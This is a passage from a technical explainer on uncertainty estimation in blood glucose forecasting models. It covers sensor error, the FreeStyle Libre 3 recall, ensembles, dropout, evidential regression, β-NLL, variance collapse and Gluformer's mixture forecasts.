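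Meal logs also contain errors. Most commercial automated insulin systems require the user to announce every meal and its size, and people often get this wrong, according to *A Probabilistic Approach to Blood Glucose Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* (Langarica, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, 2023). The network in that paper estimates a distribution for the meal error and carries it through to the glucose forecast. A model that treats logged carbohydrate as exact can still learn a wider σ after meals if the patients in its training data made similar mistakes.

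### A patient unlike the training group

A network trained on the first six OhioT1DM patients, all adults, might later forecast for a ten-year-old whose glucose moves faster. Its σ should widen, because nobody has shown that the learned rule works for children, but nothing in NLL training makes it do so. The loss was computed only on adults, so the network assigns the child's last hour of readings the σ that suited similar-looking hours in adults.

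If that σ is 12 mg/dL and the child's errors actually have a standard deviation of 20, the 95% band contains only about 76% of the readings, though it would look ordinary to the child's parents. The band may happen to be wide enough if the child's readings resemble those of an especially volatile adult. This uncertainty is epistemic, and records from more children would reduce it.

### Pressure on the sensor during sleep

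Sleeping on a sensor can squeeze fluid out of the tissue around it, which lowers the reading without changing blood glucose. The reading usually recovers after the person rolls over. A forecast of blood glucose needs a wider spread as soon as the pressure starts. A forecast of the next sensor reading also needs some extra width, because the dip may end or continue.

Training on CGM readings fits σ only to the error in predicting the next reading. If the records contain enough of these false dips, and their shape differs from that of real falls, the network can learn a large σ that allows for a rebound. If the shapes look alike, σ reflects a mixture of real and false falls. The problem is worse when a sleeper lies still on the sensor for an hour. The reading stays at 65 mg/dL, a forecast of 65 matches it, and a small σ gives a lower loss even though blood glucose is 110. The user would wake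 to an alarm for a low that isn't there, possibly with a high stated probability.

Software can remove some false dips before they reach the network. *“Smart” Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* (Sparacino, Facchinetti and Cobelli, 2010) describes a filter that corrects any reading that has changed faster than the body allows, for example by more than 4 mg/dL per minute. The filter would not correct a false dip that develops gradually.

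### A sensor that reads steadily low

Consider a sensor that always reads *b* mg/dL below the true glucose, *G*. A network trained on its readings learns to forecast the low readings, so its mean is *m* − *b*, where *m* is the forecast it would have made with an accurate sensor. The error in the forecast is

$$(G-b)-(m-b) = G-m$$

The bias appears in both the forecast and the reading used to score it, so it cancels and affects neither the loss nor σ.

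A network trained on accurate sensors can still be overconfident when the wearer's own sensor is faulty. If blood glucose is steady at 130 mg/dL and the sensor reads 40 mg/dL too low, the network receives a series of 90s and may forecast 90 with a σ of 8. The next readings will also be near 90, inside the 95% band of 74 to 106, so a test against the sensor would find no error. But the actual blood glucose is five σ above the forecast. To describe blood glucose accurately, the forecast would need a much larger σ or a higher mean. Training on accurate sensors doesn't teach the network to make either change, so the user sees a narrow band around the wrong level.

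Constant bias is only one component of sensor error. Sparacino and colleagues review a model with a delay, a drifting scale error and random noise:

$$\frac{d\,IG}{dt} = \frac{BG-IG}{\tau}, \qquad CGM = (1+d)\,IG + v$$

BG is blood glucose, and IG is glucose in the fluid between cells, where the sensor sits. IG follows BG with a delay set by τ. The scale error, *d*, can change slowly while the sensor is in use, and *v* is the random noise in each reading.

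Each component affects σ differently. If τ is 10 minutes and blood glucose is falling steadily by 2 mg/dL per minute, IG runs 20 mg/dL above blood glucose. The reading used to score the forecast is delayed too, so σ mostly excludes this difference. A *d* of −0.2 turns 150 mg/dL into 120, but *d* hardly changes in half an hour, so σ reflects it almost as little as it would a constant bias. The noise changes from one reading to the next, so it adds to the forecast error and therefore to σ. Martinsson and colleagues' noise test imitated only this component. In two recordings from the same type of sensor, the estimated noise variances were 21.4 and 1.8 (standard deviations of about 4.6 and 1.3 mg/dL), so σ could match the noise only if the readings indicated which kind of trace the network was receiving.

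Correcting scale error requires measurements from outside the sensor. In one patient, recalibrating the sensor with two blood measurements reduced the RMSE between its readings and blood glucose from 41 to 32 mg/dL.

#### The FreeStyle Libre 3 correction

In November 2025 the manufacturer Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave falsely low readings. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one production line, which had made about 3 million of the sensors in the United States. It estimated that about half of these had already been used or had expired. Worldwide, the company had received reports of 736 severe adverse events (57 in the United States) and seven deaths (none in the United States) potentially associated with the fault.

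The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classified the action as a Class I recall, its most serious type, on 4 February 2026. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* notice, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths by 7 January. The FDA warns that falsely low readings over a long period can lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin. With a correction factor of 35 mg/dL per unit, a reading that is 60 mg/dL too low reduces a bolus by about 1.7 units.

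The recall concerns the sensors, not forecasting software, but a forecaster that used their readings could not have reflected the fault in its σ. The FDA and Abbott tell patients to use a blood glucose meter when the readings don't match their symptoms or expectations.

#### Why more readings would not help

Uncertainty is usually divided into randomness in the outcome and uncertainty that more data can reduce. Uncertainty about a sensor's bias fits neither well, because the bias is a fact about the sensor, yet more readings from that sensor can't reduce the uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that such cases exist. In the simplest one, a hidden coin toss determines the answer to one question and has no effect on the training data, so the uncertainty stays at one bit however large the training set becomes. A single observation of the right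 kind removes it. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from the kind that only a different source of data can reduce.

Suppose a sensor is equally likely to be accurate or to read 40 mg/dL low, and its trace would look the same either way. A thousand more sensor readings would leave the odds even, but one good fingerstick would nearly settle whether the sensor is accurate. Young also points out that a model in this position passes every calibration test on the data it can observe, so recalibrating σ on sensor readings would not reveal the problem.

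Developers could make σ include some sensor bias by training the model to predict blood measurements. If forecast errors from other sources have a standard deviation of 12 mg/dL and bias across sensors has a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, training would move σ towards √(144 + 100), or about 15.6 mg/dL. This σ would account for bias in the study's sensors, but not in sensors from a later, faulty production line.

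### How disagreement between models adds variance

To add epistemic uncertainty, developers obtain several plausible models and measure how far their means differ. The law of total variance, which *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* applies to networks with random weights, combines this difference with the predicted variances:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of the } \sigma^2 \text{ values} + \text{variance of the means}$$

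The average σ² is the aleatoric part of the predicted variance, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part. A single network has only one mean, so its epistemic part is zero by construction.

Three models make forecasts from the same inputs:

| | Mean | σ | Chance of a reading below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 12 | 10.6% |
| Model B | 100 | 12 | 0.6% |
| Model C | 115 | 12 | under 0.01% |
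| Combined normal curve | 100 | 17.1 | 4.0% |

The average predicted variance is 144. The means are 85, 100 and 115, so their variance is (15² + 0² + 15²)/3 = 150. Adding the two gives a total variance of 294, or a standard deviation of about 17. Model B alone gives a 0.6% chance of a low, while the combined forecast gives 4%.

Replacing the three curves with one normal curve is an approximation. Averaging the three probabilities directly gives a 3.7% chance of glucose below 70, close to the 4.0% in the table. For glucose below 54, the direct average is about 0.17%, while the single curve gives about 0.36%, about twice as much.

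Disagreement between models can widen the forecast for the ten-year-old, since models that give similar forecasts for adults may give different ones for a child. It doesn't capture the low sensor's error if all the models were trained on CGM readings and now receive the same false ones, because they can all predict 90 when the blood glucose is 130.

### Ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training several complete networks, five by default. Each has a Gaussian output head and trains with the NLL on all the data, but starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different order. At forecast time every network processes the same input, and the program combines their means and variances as in the table above. In the paper's experiments, giving each network a different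 random resample of the data made the results worse.

A small test with 20 noisy points on a cubic curve compared this method with the common shortcut of training networks on squared error and using only the spread of their forecasts as the uncertainty. Learning the variance gave better uncertainty estimates, and combining networks helped most at points far from the data. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, but that matters little for glucose networks, which are small and make one forecast every few minutes.

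The deeper objection, which Young makes, is that the disagreement depends on the training procedure and not on how much the data leave unsettled. In an experiment where the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (a unit of information), the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because they had all converged on the same compromise forecast. Young also analysed linear models with more weights than examples, where many solutions fit the data. In these models the disagreement grows with the square of the size of the random starting weights, so doubling that size quadruples the epistemic variance with no change in the data.

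These problems are deliberately simple, and Young places practical ensembles somewhere between the two extremes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their ensembles gave higher uncertainty on unfamiliar data, so disagreement can be a useful warning that an input is unusual. But a variance of 150 between the means isn't measured the way a squared forecast error is, and a developer would have to check its size on patients who were not in the training data.

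### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units for each example, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015) leave it on in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. The program runs the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and treats the results as forecasts from different models. Their average is the final forecast, and their variance is the epistemic part of the predicted variance.

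Gal and Ghahramani then added a constant noise variance, which they calculated from the training settings. Kendall and Gal replaced that constant with the average σ² from a variance output, which gives the full total-variance formula. They used 50 runs per image, which made each prediction 50 times slower for some networks.

Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated Monte Carlo dropout on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. A network with dropout switched off gave a confident but absurd forecast far beyond the end of the training data. With Monte Carlo dropout, the forecast was still absurd but had a wide uncertainty band.

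The width of that band depends on the share of units that the developer chooses to drop. In a network whose forecast of 100 is the sum of ten units contributing 10 each, dropping 10% of the units at random and scaling up the rest to compensate gives forecasts with a standard deviation of 10.5. Dropping 20% raises it to 15.8. Training would adjust the weights somewhat, but the resulting spread need not match the actual uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues similarly object that a sensible estimate of model uncertainty has to depend on the training data, while developers often set the dropout rate without reference to those data.

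Some applications also leave the noise out of the predicted variance. Tan and McBeth trained their dropout networks for glucose on squared error, with no variance output, and based their uncertainty bands only on the spread of the repeated forecasts. These bands do not allow for unannounced meals or sensor noise, so they would be too narrow even if dropout measured epistemic uncertainty perfectly. Tan and McBeth found them over-confident.

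### Evidential regression

An evidential network tries to obtain both kinds of uncertainty from one run. In *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), the output layer produces four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible bell curves. The forecast is γ, and the two variances are

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

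ν acts as a count of imaginary measurements behind the mean. The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, so with a ν of 6 it is a sixth as large. During training, the program averages over all the possible bell curves, which gives a single curve with heavier tails, called a t-distribution. It then scores that curve against the actual reading.

The averaging loses information. These two outputs, both with an α of 3, produce exactly the same t-distribution:

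| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 294 | 147 | 147 | 294 |
| 6 | 504 | 252 | 42 | 294 |

Every reading gives both rows the same likelihood, so data cannot favour either. The original loss also includes a penalty equal to a constant times the size of the forecast error times (2ν + α). That penalty shrinks as ν does, so it favours the first row, and a still smaller ν with a matching β would lower it further. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) identifies this flaw, which lets the loss fall regardless of the data. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) takes it as a sign that the method's practical success is probably an artefact of the optimisation. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and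 colleagues, 2024) concludes that epistemic values from such methods are relative, so a developer could rank forecasts by them but not read them as amounts in mg/dL.

Tan and McBeth criticise an earlier evidential glucose network for building its bands from only the epistemic part of the variance, multiplied by an empirically chosen factor, although the predictive variance is the sum of the epistemic and aleatoric parts. In the table, the epistemic standard deviation is 12.1 mg/dL in one row and 6.5 mg/dL in the other, even though the predictions for the reading are identical. The total variance is safer to use for glucose bands, because the training readings do constrain it.

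## How likelihood training can misjudge the variance

The NLL is lowest when each predicted variance matches the expected squared error, but training can miss that target in two ways. Training can give too little weight to situations that are hard to forecast, which leaves a poor mean with a wide σ. A large network can also memorise its training readings, which drives σ towards zero and makes the network overconfident on new readings.

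### Why hard examples lose influence

The size of each training step depends on gradients, the rates at which the loss would change if μ or σ² changed slightly. For one example, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{NLL}}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{NLL}}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - (y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

The variance gradient pushes σ² towards the squared error. The gradient for the mean is the forecast error divided by σ², whereas in squared-error training it is the error itself. NLL training therefore weights each example by 1/σ² when it adjusts the mean.

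If σ is 8 mg/dL on a calm night and 32 after a meal, the weights are 1/64 and 1/1,024, so an error of a given size produces a gradient for the predicted mean that is 16 times as large at night. Errors are usually larger after meals, but a typical error of 32 then still gives a smaller gradient (32/1,024, or 0.031) than a typical error of 8 at night (8/64, or 0.125).

If glucose is that much less predictable after meals, the weighting makes sense, because a noisy reading carries less information about the mean. But σ can also be large because the network hasn't learned the pattern yet. Suppose a network with meal and insulin records could eventually reduce its typical post-meal error to 15 mg/dL but has only reached 32. Post-meal examples should then have a weight of 1/225, but their weight is 1/1024, less than a quarter of that. The low weight slows improvement in the predicted mean for these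 examples, which keeps σ large and the weight low. Overnight errors shrink, so σ falls and the weight on overnight examples grows.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) calls this effect "rich get richer" and demonstrates it on a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates, while one trained with the NLL still fit poorly after ten million. The RMSE with the NLL never fell below 0.1, ten times the standard deviation of the noise, even with other random starts and optimizers.

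The network first fitted roughly the best straight line through the wave, with a σ large enough to cover the errors. Errors above and below the line balanced, so training did little to bend it. The network then started to fit the wave from the left, where σ shrank and the weights rose. Seitzer and colleagues expressed each example's weight as its chance of being drawn for training. With equal weights, that chance would be about 1 in 1,000, but in the unfitted part it fell to about 1 in 100,000.

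A calibration test could miss this problem, because a wide σ can match the large errors around a poor mean. The wide band would then seem to reflect unpredictable data, although better training would have removed most of the error.

The same thing happened in a simulated task where networks predicted how an object would move when a robot acted on it. NLL training gave a fraction of the examples a large σ and largely ignored them. The group found that these were the most important examples, because they captured the physical interactions that were hard to model.

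The effect is probably milder for glucose than for the sine wave. A stretch of the wave with errors of 0.2 gets 1/400 of the weight of a stretch that the network has fitted down to the noise. Glucose readings are noisy even on nights when glucose is steady, so 1/16 is more realistic for them.

### Reducing the imbalance with β-NLL

Seitzer and colleagues propose multiplying each example's loss by σ²ᵝ, where β is a number from 0 to 1 that the developer chooses. They call the result β-NLL. The program treats the extra factor as a constant when it calculates gradients, so the factor changes how much each example counts without changing which σ is best for it. The gradients become

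$$\frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}} \quad\text{for the mean, and}\quad \frac{\sigma^2 - (y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^{4-2\beta}} \quad\text{for the variance}$$

Suppose one training example in five comes from a post-meal period with a σ of 32, and the rest come from calm nights with a σ of 8.

| β | Weight of each example | Night weight ÷ post-meal weight | Post-meal share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
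| 0 (ordinary NLL) | 1/σ² | 16 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 1/σ | 4 | 5.9% |
| 1 | equal | 1 | 20% |

With β at 1, the gradient for the mean is the same as in squared-error training, but the network still learns a σ.

Raising β gives more influence to readings that really are noisy, and their random errors can distort the predicted mean. The table below shows the effect on 12 public datasets and on the robot task. For the datasets, it shows how often each loss was statistically indistinguishable from the best method. A higher log-likelihood is better.

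| Loss | Best or tied on RMSE, of 12 | Best or tied on log-likelihood, of 12 | Robot task, RMSE | Robot task, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 5 | 3 | 0.0192 | 7.97 |
| β = 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 0.0064 | 9.28 |
| β = 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.0074 | 6.58 |
| Squared error | 12 | no σ | 0.0068 | no σ |

A β of 1 gave more accurate means than the ordinary NLL but worse likelihoods than a β of 0.5, which Seitzer and colleagues recommend as a starting point. But on a small dataset about yachts, a β of 0.5 gave an RMSE of 2.35, compared with 1.22 for the ordinary NLL, although the results varied a lot between runs. The value of the β-NLL loss also doesn't reflect the quality of the forecasts, so developers still have to monitor the ordinary NLL.

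β-NLL has already reached medical imaging. *Patch2Loc* (2025) describes a network that looks for brain lesions by predicting where in the brain a small piece of a scan came from. It uses a β of 0.5 because the ordinary NLL tends to settle on poor solutions.

### When the network memorises its training data

A network with enough weights can reproduce its training readings almost exactly, including their noise. As the errors approach zero, the variance gradient approaches 1/(2σ²), which is always positive, so training keeps lowering σ². The gradient grows as σ² falls, and the predicted variance collapses towards zero or any floor the developer has set.

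Suppose new readings differ from the forecasts with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL, but the network has memorised its training data and learned a σ of 1 mg/dL. Its 95% band extends 2 mg/dL on either side of the forecast and contains about 10% of new readings. The average NLL on those readings is about 113, compared with 4.1 for a σ of 15.

The risk depends partly on the size of the network. Going by its layer sizes, the 2019 network by Martinsson and colleagues has about 530,000 weights, and its final training used about 55,000 readings, so it could in principle memorise a great deal. To guard against this, the group used dropout rates of 20% and 30% in two layers and stopped training when results on held-out readings no longer improved. Tena and colleagues' rebuilt version of the earlier Gothenburg network has only four LSTM units and about 150 weights, far too few to memorise tens of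 thousands of readings.

### Penalising both the mean and the variance

Developers often discourage memorising by adding a penalty for large weights, known as regularization, which favours smoother outputs. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, studied how such penalties affect a pair of networks, one for the mean and one for the precision, 1/σ². The total loss is

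$$\rho\,\text{NLL} + (1-\rho)\big[\gamma\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + (1-\gamma)\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2\big]$$

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights in the mean network, and ‖φ‖² is the same sum for the precision network. A ρ near 1 means almost no penalty. A γ near 1 puts most of the penalty on the mean network.

The group replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions and used methods from statistical physics so that the results wouldn't depend on a particular network design. They found that the problem has no solution without a penalty, because a flexible enough mean can pass exactly through a reading, and σ can then shrink toward zero there.

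Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, extended the theory, proving that the loss can still fall without limit when only one of the two functions is penalized. With both penalties, a solution exists provided that the precision also has an upper limit, which is equivalent to a lower limit on σ.

| Penalty on the mean | Penalty on the precision | Typical result |
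|---|---|---|
| Very strong | Very strong | Both outputs are nearly constant |
| Strong | Weak | The mean misses real patterns, and σ follows individual training errors |
| Weak | Weak or strong | The mean memorises the readings |
| Moderate | Moderate | Both outputs follow real patterns |

In experiments on simulated data, four public datasets and a climate simulation, networks moved abruptly between these outcomes as the penalties changed. A developer would normally search over both ρ and γ. The theory suggests that the line ρ = 1 − γ always crosses the useful region, so the developer can try 20 values along it instead of 400 combinations.

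The 2023 paper compared this method with β-NLL. The data were standardised, so always forecasting the average would give a mean squared error of about 1. The new method's error was 0.11 on concrete strength and 0.01 on the yacht data, compared with 15 and 340 for β-NLL. The two were nearly equal on power-plant output, at 0.04 and 0.03. Seitzer and colleagues had obtained usable forecasts from β-NLL on the concrete and yacht data, so its failure here probably has a lot to do with how the networks were set up and trained. The new method also failed on the housing data, where its error of 1.22 suggests that it had learned very little about the mean.

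Another problem is that one of the method's two criteria for picking the penalties is the squared difference between σ and each absolute error. For normally distributed errors, the average absolute error is only about 0.8 standard deviations, so this criterion is lowest when σ is about 20% too small. A 95% band with that σ would contain about 88% of readings. Seitzer and colleagues trained networks on a similar criterion and found that it underestimated the variance.

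The theory also predicts that the penalties smooth the outputs most where training data are sparse. If that holds for glucose forecasts, σ during an unusual event, such as a rapid fall after exercise, would stay close to its value in more common situations.

### Fitting the variance afterwards

Another way to avoid collapse is to learn σ from errors on readings that the mean was not trained on. Nix and Weigend did this in 1994 as one stage of their training. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to large modern networks in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*. They train a network on squared error and freeze it, then run held-out data through it and use the NLL to fit a simple variance formula to its errors. Since the network is frozen, fitting σ can't make the forecasts worse.

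The formula takes its inputs from several of the network's layers, because the last layer may lose information that isn't needed to predict the mean. For example, a clean glucose trace and a jittery one with the same trend might lead to the same forecast, so a network trained only on the mean could discard the jitter, even though it is useful for predicting σ. The method fits a separate σ from each layer and averages the resulting bell curves.

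Jordahn and colleagues tested this on 13 prediction tasks: ten properties of molecules, a person's age from a photograph, house prices, and the release year of songs. They compared it with networks that learned μ and σ together. The table shows the average test NLL for four of the tasks, where lower is better. The third column gives the NLL after multiplying every variance from the ordinary network by one constant, chosen on held-out data.

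| Task | Ordinary NLL training | Same network, variances rescaled | Variance fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An electron energy level in molecules | 281 | −1.94 | −1.96 |
| Internal energy of molecules | 28.5 | −2.93 | −3.46 |
| Age from a photograph | 27.4 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| House prices | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

In the first three tasks, the original variances had collapsed. β-NLL didn't prevent this, with values of 62 for the electron energy level and 12 for age before rescaling. The collapsed variances often still ranked the forecasts correctly, so testing whether larger σ values go with larger errors could miss the problem.

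Fitting σ afterwards gave the best or nearly the best NLL on most tasks, but a rescaled β-NLL network did better on house prices, at 0.43. Fitting σ afterwards also tended to produce bands that were too wide. Averaged over all 13 tasks, its 80% bands contained 88.6% of outcomes and its 95% bands contained 96.8%.

In one molecular task, 200 held-out examples were enough for the method to beat the networks that learned μ and σ together. Glucose forecasts would need more, because 200 readings taken five minutes apart cover less than 17 hours from one person and may include only a few meals. The held-out data should also match the intended use. Later readings from the same patients can show that a network has memorised its training data, but they aren't enough to set σ for a new patient.

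### When to stop training and which model to keep

Developers often monitor a score on held-out data during training and keep the network from the moment when the score was best. This is called early stopping, and the result depends on the score. Consider one glucose network at two points in its training:

| | Held-out RMSE | Predicted σ | Average held-out NLL | Share of readings in the 95% band |
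|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 21 mg/dL | 21 mg/dL | 4.46 | 95% |
| Later | 20 mg/dL | 10 mg/dL | 5.22 | 67% |

The later network has a lower RMSE because its mean is slightly better, but its σ is half what it should be, so the earlier network has a lower NLL. A developer who wants a good mean and a good σ can keep the later network and correct its variance using held-out data.

Jordahn and colleagues think that using NLL to decide when to stop training may explain some of the reports that likelihood training harms the mean. When they stopped every network according to the accuracy of its mean, the different losses gave similar average errors on most tasks. Their explanation doesn't cover the sine wave, where the fit was still poor after ten million updates.

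Stopping training when the predicted mean was most accurate kept the variance from collapsing in only some tasks. The networks for house prices and song years stopped early, before they had memorised the data, and their variances were reasonable without correction. In the other tasks, the variances had already collapsed by the time the mean was most accurate.

Martinsson and colleagues chose settings by RMSE, which can't rule out a collapsed σ. They also used early stopping but don't say which score they monitored. If it was the NLL, early stopping gave some protection against such a collapse.

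### What is known for glucose

None of the glucose studies discussed here tests directly for either failure or tries β-NLL, penalties tuned separately for the mean and variance, or a variance fitted after the mean. Tan and McBeth did not include an ordinary Gaussian head in their comparison. Overlooking the Gothenburg work, they write that they know of only one earlier glucose forecaster with a predictive distribution and that its developers reported no measure of calibration.

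Indirect evidence suggests that NLL training doesn't greatly harm the predicted mean on average. In both early Gothenburg studies, networks trained on the NLL were about as accurate as networks trained on squared error. Tan and McBeth's evidential transformer, which also learns from a likelihood, had an average relative error of 4.14% at 30 minutes, compared with 4.44% for the squared-error version. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* reports that NLL training captured sharp turns in glucose better than squared error did, whereas neglecting hard examples would have made it worse at capturing them.

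There is less evidence about variance collapse. The 80% coverage in the 2017 thesis shows that σ had not collapsed in that network, but this result doesn't extend to larger networks. A developer could check for collapse by comparing σ with the actual errors on both training readings and new ones.

A model could still be accurate on average but forecast low glucose poorly. NLL training might give lows too little weight, because they are rare and their forecast errors are larger. This is an inference from the gradients and from results in other fields, and no glucose study discussed here tested it. Suppose 4% of training examples end in a low, with a σ of 24 mg/dL, and the rest have a σ of 16 mg/dL. The lows then get 1.8% of the total weight with the ordinary NLL, 2.7% with a β of 0.5, and 4% with a β of 1, which weights all examples equally. Even with equal weighting, lows have little influence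 because there are so few.

The weight also depends on the σ that the network predicts before the low happens. If glucose drops unexpectedly on a calm night, σ is small and the error is large, so the example strongly affects the mean that the network learns. The lows most at risk of neglect are those that follow meals, large boluses or exercise, when σ is already large. Researchers could test this by training the same network with β set to 0, 0.5 and 1 and comparing the errors and coverage for those lows separately.

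## What the Gaussian shape misses, especially at low glucose

A network can predict the correct mean and variance of future glucose and still give the wrong probability of a low, because it calculates that probability by assuming a normal distribution, which is symmetrical and has a single peak. The actual distribution may be skewed, with a longer tail on one side, or have two peaks.

### When two outcomes are possible

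Take someone whose glucose is falling and who may or may not eat in the next half hour. With chance 0.8 they eat, and the later reading follows a normal curve with a mean of 110 mg/dL and a σ of 10. With chance 0.2 they don't, and it follows a normal curve with a mean of 60 and the same σ. The network receives only CGM readings, so it can't tell which will happen. The overall mean is 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 60 = 100, and the variance is

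$$10^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 50^2 = 500$$

which gives a σ of about 22.4. NLL training aims for exactly this mean and variance, so more data or better training would not change them.

| | True distribution | Single normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reading below 54 | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Chance of a reading below 70 | 16.8% | 9.0% |
| Chance of a reading from 80 to 90 | 2.1% | 14.2% |
| Chance of a reading above 140 | 0.1% | 3.7% |
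| Chance of a reading from 56 to 144 | 93% | 95% |

The normal curve underestimates the chance of a low by about half. It moves that probability to values that almost never occur, such as 85 mg/dL, which is too low if the person eats and too high if they don't. Its 95% interval still covers about 93% of readings, so a coverage test would find little wrong. But nearly all the misses are on the dangerous side, with 7% of readings falling below the interval instead of the 2.5% expected under a normal curve.

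A mean and a variance only loosely constrain the probability in a tail. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance of a value at least *d* below the mean can be anything up to σ²/(σ² + *d*²). With a mean of 100 and a variance of 500, the chance of a reading below 70 could be anywhere from zero to about 36%, and the figure of 9% comes from assuming a Gaussian shape.

Skew can push the error the other way. Suppose the true distribution has a mean of 100 and a σ of 30 but is log-normal (the logarithm of glucose follows a normal curve), with a long upper tail and a short lower one. The true chance of a reading below 54 is then 2.5%, but a normal curve with the same mean and σ gives 6.3%. The true chance of a reading above 180 is 1.6%, but the normal curve gives 0.4%. Someone relying on the normal curve would get too many warnings of serious lows and too few of highs.

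It is hard to tell from glucose records alone how often real forecasts look like either example, so the evidence has to come from the forecasts themselves. Rodriguez-Almeida, Betancort and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability in Personalized Glucose Prediction*, state that the Gaussian assumption is not effective for modelling glucose over time. *Continuous-time learning of probability distributions* (2026) uses five bell curves to describe glucose and its rate of change in a trial of 102 young children with type 1 diabetes, and interprets each curve as a "glycemic regime". But these curves describe all of a child's readings over a period, whereas a forecast starts from what has just happened. If a person's glucose stays near 100 at night and near 180 by day, the distribution of their readings has two peaks, but each half-hour forecast could still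 be close to Gaussian.

### Gluformer

*Gluformer* (Sergazinov, Armandpour and Gaynanova, 2022) is the best-known attempt to forecast glucose with a more flexible shape than a single Gaussian. It runs a transformer several times with Monte Carlo dropout. Each run outputs a bell curve with its own variance, and the forecast is the average of these curves. Training maximises the likelihood of the observed glucose under that average, so different runs can represent different outcomes, such as eating and not eating.

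The group first tested the mixture on artificial series that began in the same range and then either rose or fell. The mixture reproduced both branches and had a test log-likelihood of −0.65 (higher is better), compared with −4.21 for a version of the network trained on squared error, which corresponds to a Gaussian assumption.

The patient data came from 38 people with type 1 diabetes and contained about 399,000 CGM readings after the group removed stretches where consecutive readings differed by more than 40 mg/dL. This filter may also have removed some of the sharpest falls in glucose. Each forecast covered the next 12 readings, or one hour, and used the previous 180, which span 15 hours at five-minute intervals (the paper gives 36 hours).

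| | Mixture | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| Test log-likelihood | −2.67 | −12.82 |
| Median RMSE | 15.40 mg/dL | 14.73 mg/dL |
| Median percentage error | 7.78% | 7.82% |
| Median RMSE, hours that included a low | 14.03 mg/dL | 13.55 mg/dL |
| Median percentage error, hours that included a low | 15.75% | 18.28% |

Accuracy was similar, but the likelihoods differed greatly. Sergazinov and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the true distribution of future glucose is not close to Gaussian and probably has several peaks.

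The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shape, because the Gaussian version had no variance output. The group calculated one variance from its pooled errors and applied it to every patient, moment and reading, so a forecast for five minutes ahead had the same σ as one for an hour ahead. The Gaussian version also treated the errors in the 12 readings as independent. In the mixture, according to the group's *Gluformer* conference poster, each run sets a mean and variance for the whole hour, so the mixture can learn that a forecast that is too high at 30 minutes is probably too high at 35.

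Any of these differences could raise the log-likelihood even if no predicted curve were skewed or two-peaked. The gap to explain is 10.15, and the gains below are calculated for hypothetical but plausible errors.

| Improvement to the Gaussian version | Gain over 12 readings |
|---|---|
| σ grows in proportion to the horizon | 4.0 |
| σ is 8 for half of the forecasts and 32 for the rest, instead of 23 for all | 4.5 |
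| The model includes a correlation of 0.9 between errors five minutes apart | 9.1 |

A fair test of the shape would compare the mixture with a Gaussian output head that predicts a σ for each input and each horizon and allows for correlated errors. The paper doesn't make this comparison. It includes calibration plots for the mixture, which look good at all 12 horizons, but none for the Gaussian version. It also doesn't check how accurately either version predicts the probability of low glucose.

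#### Are the likelihoods on the same scale?

Like NLL values, the two scores are comparable only if the group calculated both in the same units. For the Gaussian version, the paper's formula for 12 readings is

$$-6 - 6\log(2\pi\sigma^2) = -12.82$$

which gives a σ of 0.70. That can't be in mg/dL, since the typical error was about 15 mg/dL, so the group must have rescaled the readings. The other methods in the paper seem to be on this scale too. ARIMA, a classical statistical method, had an RMSE of 17.65, which should lower a 12-reading score by about 2.2 relative to the Gaussian version, and its score was 2.1 lower.

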